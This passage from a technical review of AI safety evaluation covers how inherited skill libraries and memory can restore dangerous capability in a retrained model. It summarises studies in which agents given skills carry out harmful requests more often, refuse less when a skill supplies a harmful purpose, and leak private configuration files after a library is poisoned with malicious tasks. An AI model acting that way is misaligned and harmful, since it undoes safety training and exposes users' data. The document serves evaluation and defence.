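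The benchmark may also understate what a library adds when an agent repeats an old job. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained a task's file names, expected outputs or exact commands, because they would give away the answer. A working library need not exclude such skills, so it may hold the exact commands for the job.

The same model can gain more from skills in one harness than in another. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. An evaluator who attached the right skill library but used the wrong harness could therefore still underestimate B.

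Models did worse with skills they had written themselves. Li and colleagues had three pairings write skills and then attempt each task with only those skills. Their pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, quote a loss of 1.3 points from the first version of that study, which was close to no effect. In the newer runs, Li and colleagues found that models sometimes never opened the skills they had written, spent effort they needed for the task on writing skills, or followed confident instructions that were wrong.

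This result is weak evidence against the usefulness of inherited libraries, because the models wrote their skills before trying the task, whereas A would have saved procedures that had already worked. In the transfer studies, where libraries came from practice on similar tasks, models usually gained from their own skills. The result does suggest that an evaluator can't make up for A's missing files by asking B to write instructions before it starts.

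Dong and colleagues object that hand-picked skills show the most a skill could contribute, because a person has already decided which knowledge is relevant. In deployment, an agent has to find the right skill among many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the skills for a task and that many failures came afterwards. But each task's skill folder held only skills selected for that task, so the search was easier than in a large library.

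SkillBuffBench is designed to address this with tasks from biology and materials science. In one biology task, an agent ranks the genes that a given gene might regulate, so that researchers can decide which to test in the laboratory. In another, it measures a cluster of cells from three-dimensional microscope images. Agents attempt each task with no skills, with hand-picked skills, and with an installed library they must search. They then repeat all three conditions with memory of earlier successes. The tasks are harmless and the results are not yet out, but the same design would suit an inherited library.

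### A hacking experiment with no clear gain

Chacko and colleagues studied offensive hacking directly by re-analysing 180 runs of an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or website to find hidden text. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and standard security tools. It attempted each of 15 challenges three times under each of four conditions, which differed only in the written guidance it received.

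| Guidance | Length in tokens | Challenges solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| Lessons, templates and navigation guides | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

The guidance predated the SKILL.md format, and the agent received all of it at the start instead of opening files as needed. Chacko and colleagues treat the shortest version as a test without skills and the longest as a test with a full set. The lessons are the closest match to an inherited library because they came from earlier debugging sessions.

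The full set of skills added 8.9 percentage points, or four more solved runs out of 45. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, so skills could have lowered the solve rate slightly, had no effect, or helped more than they did on average in *SkillsBench*. The interval treats the 45 runs in each condition as independent, although they came from only 15 challenges. A test would need many more runs to detect a gain of this size.

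Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills add little when the environment gives an agent good feedback. In this experiment, the tools returned structured results, the same action gave the same result each time, and the agent learned within seconds whether an attack had worked, so it could correct its mistakes without consulting a written procedure. In medicine or manufacturing, where feedback may be slow or incomplete, an agent may depend more on instructions. If they are right, the same skills would help more if the tools returned plain, unstructured text.

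A ceiling effect could also explain the result. The agent solved 35 of 45 runs without guidance, which left only ten failures for the skills to correct. With the full set of skills it failed six, a 40% reduction. By the same measure, skills removed an average of 25.5% of failures in *SkillsBench*, and no pairing there exceeded 38.7%. The hacking gain therefore looks large as a share of the original failures, even though it is small in percentage points. With so few failures, it could still be due to chance.

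The results on the security tasks in *SkillsBench* could fit either explanation. Agents started much lower there, at 29.5%, and gained 18.9 points, as the ceiling explanation predicts. But they worked in command-line harnesses, which may have given less structured feedback, so the feedback hypothesis could also explain the larger gain. Chacko and colleagues propose varying the feedback and the skills separately, on harder challenges that agents often fail.

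The two explanations predict different results for an unlearned model. If the ceiling hid the benefit, B could gain a lot from A's files, because B starts low. If feedback can replace skills, B might work out the missing procedure by trial and error, and an isolated test with good tools would already show this. However, a model that learns from feedback that an attempt failed still has to think of something better to try. Sonnet 4.5 had not undergone unlearning and knew many techniques to fall back on.

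Old lessons can mislead an agent. One challenge required a timing attack, which infers a secret from how long a program takes to respond. The agent failed all three attempts without guidance, succeeded in two of three with the attack templates, and succeeded in one of three with the full set, because the added lessons steered it towards an unsuitable technique. Three runs per condition are too few to establish a pattern, but B could inherit A's mistaken conclusions along with its working procedures.

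### Harmless skills and harmful requests

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave agents harmless skills and then asked them to do harmful things. They tested Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano, none of which is a leading model. The benchmarks were SafeAgentBench (household tasks for a simulated robot), AgentHarm (multi-step tasks with online tools) and LPS-Bench (long computer tasks).

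The benchmarks supplied 316 harmful requests, each paired with a related harmless one. The skills came from successful runs on other harmless requests. For each new request, a search program gave the agent the three most relevant skills. The model, tools and safety instructions were the same with and without skills.

Zhang and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent carried out, rather than just proposed, at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. They recorded separately whether the agent achieved the harmful goal. The table gives average percentages across the five models, first without skills and then with them.

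| Benchmark | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful requests leading to an unsafe action | Harmful goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 64.1 → 71.5 | 55.2 → 70.9 | 32.6 → 44.7 |
| AgentHarm | 64.6 → 75.4 | 24.7 → 30.9 | 10.3 → 12.7 |
| LPS-Bench | 32.3 → 45.0 | 49.5 → 58.5 | 33.0 → 37.0 |
| All three | 53.7 → 64.0 | 43.1 → 53.4 | 25.3 → 31.4 |

On average, skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks and the rate of unsafe actions by 10.3 points each. The unsafe rate rose for every model on every benchmark, by 21.0 points for gpt-oss-20b on the household tasks but only 1.2 points for Nemotron-30B on LPS-Bench.

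Skills written by human experts had a similar effect, adding 8.7 points on harmless tasks and raising the unsafe rate by 12.7 points. The problem is therefore not limited to libraries written by a model.

Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs on the same request with and without skills. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. These counts match Qwen3-30B's results, so they appear to describe that model alone. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a rule but did not achieve the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed goals would have missed them.

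An agent with skills may take more unsafe actions because it refuses less often or because it gets further into the task before failing, and the study does not separate these explanations. The paper's example fits the first. Asked to microwave a phone, the agent without skills refused, while the agent with skills noted the danger and did it anyway. On average, agents achieved the harmful goal in about 59% of runs with an unsafe action, whether or not they had skills. Skills therefore seem to have made agents more likely to start doing harm but no better at finishing it. This is only weak evidence, though, because reaching the first unsafe action can also take ability.

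### Why relevance matters

A longer prompt might weaken an agent's safety training whatever the prompt contains. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the relevant skills with random skills from the same library and with unrelated descriptive text of the same length.

| Text added to the prompt | Average rate of unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 39.1% |
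| Random skills | 43.4% |
| Skills that match the request | 53.4% |

Adding random skills barely changed the average unsafe rate, and adding unrelated text lowered it slightly. Only the matching skills raised it, so the length of the added text alone cannot explain the effect. Random skills did raise the unsafe rate on the household tasks from 55.2% to 63.5%, perhaps because household procedures resemble one another, but they lowered it on the other two benchmarks.

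The procedures within the skills mattered more than the descriptions around them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the procedures, Qwen3-30B's unsafe rate on the household tasks fell from 86.7% to 67.3%, slightly below its rate with no skills. Removing the descriptions instead lowered it to 78.7%. On AgentHarm, removing the descriptions raised the unsafe rate from 30.7% to 35.6%.

They also replaced each skill with the raw record of the run it came from. The rate on the household benchmark was then 70.7%, close to the 71.3% without skills. On the other two benchmarks, the rates with records were 2.0 and 6.2 points above the no-skill rates, but still below the rates with skills. Turning experience into instructions seems to make a model more likely to act on it. If the same holds for other models, A's skill files would affect B's behaviour more than A's old logs would.

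Improving the skills made agents less safe. For all five models on AgentHarm and SafeAgentBench, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-nano edit the skill library over 100 rounds, using feedback from harmless tasks only, and chose among the edits by success on those tasks. By the end, the success rate on harmless tasks had risen by a further 9.6 points on average, the rate of unsafe actions by 4.9 and the rate of achieved harmful goals by 5.4. Every final library produced a higher rate of unsafe actions than the one it started from.

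An organisation could follow the same process without noticing the risk. Staff would keep improving A's library on everyday work, and the automatic checks would show better results each month. If a developer trained B to refuse harmful requests but measured refusals with an empty skill folder, B might refuse less often once the improved skills were attached. The five models had ordinary safety training, and stronger refusal training might reduce this effect.

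Checking actions during a run reduced unsafe behavior more than any property of the skills did. Zhang and colleagues added a separate checker that reviewed each proposed action and ended the run if it classified one as unsafe. With skills attached, the checker cut Qwen3-30B's unsafe rate from 86.7% to 44.0% on the household tasks, from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm and from 66.2% to 20.0% on LPS-Bench. It also lowered performance on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points. Even with the checker, attaching skills raised the unsafe rate by 5.3 points on the household tasks and 3.1 on LPS-Bench.

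### Skills with a harmful purpose

A's library could also contain skills whose whole purpose is harmful, as in the opening example. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested how six models respond to such skills. They collected 98,440 skills from two public registries and had a model score each one against Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies. The model flagged 4,858 (4.93%), but about a quarter of the flagged skills in a hand-checked sample were not harmful.

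Of the benchmark's 200 harmful skills, 130 serve prohibited purposes, such as cyber attacks or fraud. The other 70 give advice in fields such as medicine or finance without the human review and disclosure of AI use that the policies require. Jiang and colleagues wrote skills themselves for categories with too few real examples. They left out all scripts and asked the models for answers and plans, so the results measure willingness to help, not success in causing harm.

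Each conversation began as if the model had just opened the skill. The user then either made an explicitly harmful request or only asked for a detailed plan to carry out the skill's purpose. In a comparison condition, the user made the same explicit request with no skill present. The table shows how often each model refused on the prohibited skills, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Explicit request, no skill | Explicit request, with skill | Skill only, no stated task |
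|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 | 99 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94 | 67 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 72 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 81 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74 | 45 | 0 |
| Average | 91 | 65 | 15 |

A model also scored how harmful each response was, from 0 for a refusal or harmless answer to 1 for a fully usable harmful one. Across all 200 skills, the average score rose from 0.27 with no skill to 0.47 with a skill and an explicit request, then to 0.76 with a skill and no stated task. For the prohibited skills alone, it rose from 0.08 to 0.34 and then 0.79. Scores rose both because there were fewer refusals and because answers were more detailed, since the skill gives the tested model material to work from.

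For cyber attacks, the average harm score on explicit requests was 0.08 without a skill and 0.65 with one. The higher score was the highest of any prohibited category in the explicit-request condition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to recognise harm when a request looks like routine technical work. Skills made much less difference in fields such as medicine and finance, where models almost never refused in any condition.

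GPT-5.4-Mini is the most useful comparison for a B that has learned to refuse. It refused explicit requests almost every time, with or without the skill. But when the user named no harmful task and just asked it to plan how to do what the skill was for, it refused only about half the time. B's users might make that kind of request innocently, for example by asking B to follow the team's usual procedure. An evaluator who used only explicit requests would miss this and conclude that the model's refusals were robust.

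Jiang and colleagues did not test a harmless skill of similar length, so part of the drop in refusals could come from the format of the conversation, which already shows the model using a tool. The control in Zhang and colleagues' study makes extra length an unlikely explanation but does not test this format. Jiang and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they could not turn it off. A model that reasons before it answers might notice a skill's purpose more often.

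### Harm from an ordinary request

Refusal training works on requests a model can recognise as harmful. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill library can cause harm when the request is innocent. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard set-up. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up on a fresh copy of the code. The agent follows the saved skill and sends out the private files.

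Mao and colleagues' benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, has 525 tasks in 25 sequences. Each sequence begins with 18 tasks, alternating three malicious ones with three related harmless ones, and the system updates the skill library after every three. After all 18, the system clears everything except the library and gives the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers had already confirmed that an agent without the library did these harmless tasks safely, so they could trace later harm to the skills.

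The study tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods of updating skills, in 21 combinations. The agent wrote unsafe skills in every combination. In 19, it retrieved at least one of them in the new session, and in 15 it caused harm there (14 according to a second judging model). In the worst combination, the agent caused harm on 30.7% of the harmless tasks in the new session.

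When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while agents completed about as many tasks. A few malicious tasks were enough to contaminate a library. In two combinations they studied more closely, harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Malicious tasks did not cause all the harm in those two combinations, since some occurred without them.

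These rates do not estimate how often ordinary libraries cause harm, because Mao and colleagues built the sequences around weaknesses that an automated attacker had already found, and nine of the 18 early tasks were malicious. The study is better evidence of how harm passes through a library. On one agent, an updating method wrote unsafe skills that scored as the most general in the study, but in the new session the agent never retrieved them and did no harm.

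MiniMax-M2.7 ran every agent program, so the same model always wrote and executed the skills. A different executor might recognize that a saved procedure is dangerous, especially if its developer trained it to check files for dangerous content. But if its training covered only users' requests, it would probably not refuse a request for the standard set-up.

Mao and colleagues also tried cleaning the library with a system called SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe passages when an agent writes a skill and ranks skills partly by risk when an agent searches for one. For two updating methods on one agent program, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that tested repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them reduced harm to 5.3% and kept the completion rate at 52.0%.

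### When agents complied most without skills

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes a control with the opposite result. The study tested whether two skills that are safe alone can become dangerous together. For example, an agent with one skill that reads private files and another that sends data over the internet could leak those files. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills from a public registry. After a person checked a sample of the dangerous combinations the scanner reported, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of those reports were real risks.

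They then tested whether having such a pair made models more willing to carry out an attack. Six models received the same harmful request three times under each of five conditions, which differed only in the skills available.

| Skills available | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
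| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Models complied in 94% of runs without skills and in 64% of runs with any of the four sets. Compliance was no higher with the risky pair than with the unrelated one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the skills affected only which actions were possible, and that the request and the model's disposition determined the outcome.

This conflicts less with the other studies than it appears to. The models complied with almost every request even without skills, so skills could hardly have raised compliance. A request that the models usually refused would have been a better test of whether skills weaken refusals. The skills also did not describe how to carry out the attack. One of the pair, for example, was a tool for managing notes. In this they resemble the random skills and unrelated text in Zhang and colleagues' control, which did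 not raise the average unsafe rate either.

The drop from 94% to 64% may still be real. Unrelated text lowered the unsafe rate by four points in Zhang and colleagues' study, so extra material may sometimes distract a model from a harmful request or make it more cautious. But 18 runs per condition, spread over six models, are too few to show how large the effect is. The models also had no tools in this control, so Wang and colleagues could record only what the models agreed to do.

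Results differed much more between models than between sets of skills. In a separate test with the same kind of request and a risky pair attached, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for the full attack in all nine runs, Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only the first step in eight of nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The control without skills included none of these three models, and Wang and colleagues do not assume that its result applies to Haiku. B might refuse as consistently as Sonnet or comply as readily as Haiku.

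## How to test a model together with its skills and memory

To measure B's joint score, an evaluator runs B on hazardous tasks with a fixed copy of A's library and memory. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports isolated and joint scores for small models trained on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation. One model, trained with a skill library, solved 42.1% of the tasks without the library and 62.1% with it. Another, trained without any library, solved 58.6%, so the first model scored much lower than the second when tested alone but slightly higher when tested with its library.

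These two scores show how much the files matter. To learn why, and what to do about the files, the evaluator needs to test more conditions and carefully control what each run contains.

### Preparing the files

The evaluator starts by copying everything the harness loads into a session: skill folders, persistent memory, instruction files and any notes from earlier agents. The evaluator then records a cryptographic hash of each copy, a short code that changes if any file changes. In SkillBuffBench, Dong and colleagues record hashes of the harness, tools, task files and scoring program so that anyone can trace a score to its inputs. A joint score also needs hashes of the skill library and memory.

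The evaluator restores the copy before every run. Otherwise B could save what it learned on its first attempt and read it on the second. For runs without memory, Dong and colleagues use a new session, working folder and memory store each time. For runs with memory, the evaluator can load A's records at the start and discard whatever B adds. In a separate series of tasks, the evaluator could keep B's additions to measure how quickly B builds on what it inherited.

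The evaluator also lists which model wrote each item, and may have to work this out from the folder's edit history and logs of which model was running at the time. Text and scripts need separate entries, because a later model may have rewritten A's instructions without changing A's script. The evaluator can then test A's skills separately from those that people or other models wrote. If one of A's skills proves dangerous, the developer can also use the list to look for copies in other libraries.

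Next, the evaluator removes answers to the test tasks. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues use an automatic checker to reject tasks whose skills give away the solution. *SkillRevise* (2026) describes a manual audit that allows reusable guidance but not task answers or facts about the hidden scoring program. It also helps to restrict the agent's access. *SkillEvolver* (2026) describes a harness that blocks every tool call outside the run's own folder, so the agent cannot open the tests or a skill stored elsewhere.

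Leaks can survive these checks. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the prompts, skills and scoring programs in SkillsBench. One task required a distance accurate to within 0.01 km, which depended on using a particular map projection. The skill named the projection, but the prompt did not. Scores on this task rose from 4.9% without the skill to 77.1% with it. The prompts for two other tasks had similar omissions, and the average gain across the three tasks was 74.6 points. Excluding these tasks would have lowered the average gain in their data from 18.7 to 16.1 points. The skills also contained useful guidance, so the omissions explain only part of the gains on these tasks. An evaluator can avoid the problem by stating every scoring requirement in the prompt.

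Removing too much from the library is also a risk in a dangerous-capability evaluation. If A's library contains the exact commands for breaking into a real company network, those commands are part of the hazard. The evaluator should remove only material that A learned from the test itself. Writing new test tasks after freezing the library mostly avoids this problem, because A cannot have saved answers to tasks that did not yet exist.

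### Matching the runs

B must have the same tools, instructions and limits in every condition. Dong and colleagues assign tools to tasks rather than to harnesses, so a harness with more built-in tools gains no advantage. They also fix the limits on time, tokens and rounds of work. If a network fault or a software licence problem stops a run, they repeat it instead of counting it as a failure by the model.

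An evaluator should check that runs meant to have no skill library don't have one. Zhang and Long describe a review of 190 SkillsBench runs in the OpenHands harness. The harness had listed 48 built-in skills in 155 of the 184 runs with skills, and in four of the six runs that were supposed to have none. Reading the opening prompt of each run would catch this.

A service that slows down or changes partway through the test can also bias the comparison. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) recommends mixing the conditions in a single queue, so that they run under the same load and at the same time of day.

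The limits should be as generous as those B will have in deployment. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on tasks in astrophysics and genomics. The agent's score depended more on how much information it received, from none to a full recipe for the task, than on the time limit or the size of the model. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. A short time limit might therefore hide much of what B could do with A's procedures.

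Researchers disagree about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies. Dong and colleagues set it to zero wherever they can. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing it just to reduce noise, because that can alter the model's behaviour and bias the score. For a release decision, the temperature used in deployment is the better choice, since the evaluator wants to know how the deployed system behaves.

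Finally, the evaluator keeps the full log of each run. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reports how often agents read the skill that matched their task, which helps distinguish a skill that did not help from one the agent never opened. Logs can also show changes in behaviour that scores don't reflect. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that skills changed the average pass rate on 49 tasks by only 0.34 points, while the agents' behaviour differed in 696 places. Each task was run only once per condition, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

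### What each comparison isolates

The table extends the earlier example of models A and B. Each row compares two conditions that differ in one respect.

| Condition | Compared with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| B, inherited library | B, no library | The effect of the inherited skills |
| B, inherited library after filtering | B, full inherited library | The effect of the skills that the filter removed |
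| B, inherited library | B, a library B wrote with equal effort | The effect of inheritance, beyond that of having any library |
| B, irrelevant skills of equal length | B, no library | The effect of a longer prompt and of having skills at all |
| B, no library, memory on | B, no library, memory off | The effect of memory alone |
| B, inherited library, memory on | B, inherited library, memory off | The effect of memory once B has the skills |
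| A, inherited library and memory | B, the same library and memory | How much retraining lowered the ability of the whole system |

Memory is off except where the table marks it as on. The filter in the second row removes skills that look hazardous, so that row tests a possible remedy. If B's score barely falls, either the filter missed the important skills or B can score nearly as well without them.

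"Equal effort" covers practice tasks, attempts and rounds of maintenance. B may still save fewer useful skills because it fails more of the hazardous practice tasks, but the comparison remains fair because retraining causes those failures.

The irrelevant skills are worth including because, in Zhang and colleagues' tests of harmful requests (described earlier), only skills that matched the request raised the average rate of unsafe actions.

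If the full library produces a high score, the evaluator can look for the skills responsible. Zhu and colleagues do this during training by running the same task several times, randomly choosing which attempts receive each skill, and comparing the success rates with and without it. Because each skill is assigned independently, a useless skill does not get credit just for appearing alongside a useful one. An evaluator could use the same method on B to decide which files to delete.

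### A working factorial design

SkillBuffBench already uses a factorial design, testing each of the three skill conditions described earlier with memory on and with memory off. Dong and colleagues plan to run 11 models in each of four harnesses (Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Ginkley). With four tasks and three repeats, that makes 288 runs per model, or 3,168 for all 11. Because every model runs in every harness, the researchers can tell a weak model from a harness that presents skills badly.

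Practising researchers contributed the tasks. Programs grade the results without relying on a language model's judgement, and most can give partial credit. The agents have no open internet access, and Dong and colleagues discard any run in which an agent tries to reach a blocked source.

To test B, an evaluator would need to replace the tasks with hazardous ones, add A as the old model, and supply A's library and memory. Agents in the current design read memories of successes from the same experiment, so the design measures the value of an agent's own experience rather than the value of what it inherited. The design also lacks a condition with irrelevant skills of equal length.

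Four tasks are too few to support general conclusions. Dong and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws four tasks from the original four, with replacement, and recalculates the average gain. If all four tasks show a gain, however small, the average in every draw is also a gain, so the 95% interval excludes zero. If skills had no real effect and each task were equally likely to show a small gain or a small loss by chance, the tasks would show all gains or all losses one time in eight. The method would therefore produce a false positive at least 12.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Dong and colleagues plan to add more tasks.

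### Choosing a library

When deployments differ, no single library can represent them all, so the evaluator has to choose one based on the question the test should answer.

Testing B with the developer's own library shows what B can do inside the company and in agents the company hosts. This library is available before release, and it may be unusually strong if staff have used A for security work or AI research. But some of its scripts may depend on internal systems and fail elsewhere.

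An evaluator can test a random sample of customers' libraries to estimate how common dangerous combinations are in actual use, but the sample can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of customers have a library that takes B over the threshold, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time. The evaluator would need about 300 libraries for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling more heavily from security firms and long-standing users of A would find dangerous cases sooner, but the evaluator would then have to weight the results to estimate how common such cases are.

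If customers refuse to hand over private files, they could run the test on their own systems and return only the scores, the hashes and a short description of what the skills do. SkillBuffBench already publishes only the purpose of its skills, because several belong to outside contributors.

Testing B with a public collection shows what anyone could do with B after downloading skills. Other evaluators can repeat the test with the same files. Large samples are practical. Li cites a study that drew 17,022 skills from a population of 170,226 and found 520 that leaked passwords or other credentials. But someone planning an attack would search for the most useful skills, so the evaluator should do the same in addition to sampling. The public collection also gives a baseline for judging how much A's private files add.

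To test how capable B could become with good preparation, the evaluator can give it a strong library. The evaluator could have A practise on tasks similar to the test, save only procedures that pass a check, and then adapt them to B. For this purpose, A should run without refusal training. The library would itself be dangerous and would need tight security. Letting people use it only through an agent might not be enough, since Li describes research in which outsiders needed only a few interactions to infer how paid skills worked.

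Testing the deliberately strong library first makes sense for a release decision. If B stays well below the threshold with it, weaker libraries are unlikely to change the decision, although one that suits B unusually well still could. If B crosses the threshold, testing the other libraries helps show how realistic the danger is.

### How many runs the test needs

Chacko and colleagues' hacking experiment shows how easily a test can be too small. Suppose its solve rates of 77.8% without skills and 86.7% with the full set were the true rates, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately

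n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 285 runs per condition. Chacko and colleagues had 45, enough to reliably detect only gains of about 19 points or more.

Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. In the invented example, detecting B's rise from 15% to 42% with A's library would take about 40 runs per condition. Distinguishing that 42% from the 22% B reached with its own library would take about 80, and detecting the seven-point gain from B's own library would take about 480.

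These figures assume that runs are independent, as if each used a new task drawn at random. But repeated runs on the same task tend to give similar results, because some tasks are harder than others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

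With T runs per task, the variance of the average score equals the variance for the same number of independent runs multiplied by 1 + (T − 1) × ICC. For three runs per task and an ICC of 0.5, this factor is 2. The evaluator would then need 570 runs per condition instead of 285, and Chacko and colleagues' 45 runs would be as informative as about 22 independent ones.

Using the same tasks in both conditions recovers some of this loss. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its difficulty cancels out when the evaluator compares the conditions task by task. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks that such a paired comparison needs:

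n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₀²/K + σ₁²/K) / δ².

In this formula, ω² measures how much the library's true effect varies between tasks, and σ₀² and σ₁² measure the run-to-run variation on a task without and with the library, respectively. K is the number of runs per task in each condition, and δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The next table applies the formula to the hacking experiment's success rates, assuming an ICC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between the tasks' success rates in the two conditions.

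| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 175 | about 175 |
| 3 | about 80 | about 240 |
| 10 | about 45 | about 450 |
| Unlimited | about 31 | Unlimited |

Repeating each task three times raises the total from about 175 runs to 240. Under these assumptions, no number of repeats on 15 challenges would be enough, because repeats don't measure how the library would affect other challenges. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise advise using more tasks and fewer repeats when the budget is fixed. In their example of 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gave a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each.

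Some published rules give much smaller numbers because they have a narrower purpose. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates how many times to run a whole benchmark as 16 × sd²/gap², where sd is the standard deviation of the score between runs. For a 2-point gap and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this gives nine runs, the same figure that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports. Nine runs would show whether two agents differ on that benchmark, but not whether the difference holds for other tasks.

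Related tasks reduce the information further. If ten challenges all use the same vulnerable program, a skill that works on one may work on all ten. Miller found that accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

A full test takes a lot of running time but is feasible. With three runs on each of 80 tasks, eight conditions would take 1,920 runs, or about 640 hours if each run lasted 20 minutes. Many of these can run in parallel. The evaluator can also start with B's isolated and joint scores and add the other conditions only if the joint score comes close to the threshold.

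### Which score should decide

A release decision should depend on the highest credible joint score. Suppose 95 customers have libraries with which B scores 16, and five have libraries with which it scores 42. The average is 17.3, well below the invented threshold of 30, but five customers have a system above it. If one of those five misuses B, the 95 weaker libraries do not reduce the harm. AUBench's definition of recoverability uses a maximum over conditions for a similar reason.

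A maximum score can be unfair if the evaluator may invent any library, because a file containing a complete solution would let almost any capable agent pass. A library is credible if somebody already has it, or if people the developer worries about could realistically build or obtain it. The evaluator should write down this standard before testing, so that nobody can dismiss a library just because its score was inconvenient.

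The highest score in a set is also partly luck. If B's true score were 30% with each of five libraries, and the evaluator ran B 45 times with each, the highest observed score would average about 38%. Zhang and Long found a related problem in rules that load skills only when a model seems to need them. One type of rule appeared to improve scores by 2 to 3 points. When they shuffled the labels showing which runs had skills, so that skills could have no effect, the apparent improvement was 4 to 7 points. This false improvement arose because they used the same noisy runs to determine the rule's choices and to score it. On fresh runs, they found no significant improvement. An evaluator should likewise repeat the highest-scoring condition with new runs and use the new score.

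Failing to find a difference does not show that B is safe. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports such results as "no difference was detected" because its experiments were too small to show that two agents were equal. To clear B, the evaluator should show that B's score is probably below the threshold. If B solved ten of 45 independent runs, its observed score would be 22%, but the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 36%, so a true score above 30% would still be plausible.

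The statistical tool in *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons, since testing many pairs of models will produce some differences by chance. This correction helps an evaluator work out why B's score rose. In a safety test, however, the stricter standard of proof makes a real danger easier to miss, so the release rule should be based on one upper limit fixed in advance.

The number of attempts also matters. Dong and colleagues report both the share of tasks that an agent solves on every attempt and the share it solves at least once in three attempts. An attacker who can retry easily needs only one success, so the second figure is more relevant to misuse. If an evaluation uses that figure, its threshold must also be defined for three attempts.

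### When to test again

A joint score describes one version of the files. Testing after every correction to a skill would be impractical, but some changes should trigger a new test:

- Someone adds or edits skills or scripts in a hazardous field, or imports a library from elsewhere.
- Maintenance merges skills, rewrites their descriptions or adapts them to B.
- The developer changes the search function, the tools or the permissions, so B may find more skills or run scripts that used to fail.
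- The developer replaces or retrains the model.
- The library or memory has grown by a set amount since the last full test.

A new skill that is safe alone can still be dangerous in combination with others. A review of only the new skill could miss this, so the test should use the whole library.

Developers could run a short automatic test whenever the files' hash changes, and a full test after any change on the list or any rise in the short test's score. A short test of 40 runs would miss small gains, so developers should compare each version with the last one that had a full test. If they compared each version only with the one before, many small gains could add up unnoticed.

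Routine maintenance cannot replace these tests. Zhu and colleagues track each skill, including when it entered the library, how often the system selected it and how it affected success. They remove a skill as harmful only after at least ten comparisons, and if its estimated effect plus two standard errors is below zero. This rule protects useful skills from removal after a run of bad luck, but it is slow. One skill that lowered the success rate by 11 points stayed in the library until step 91 of a 160-step training run.

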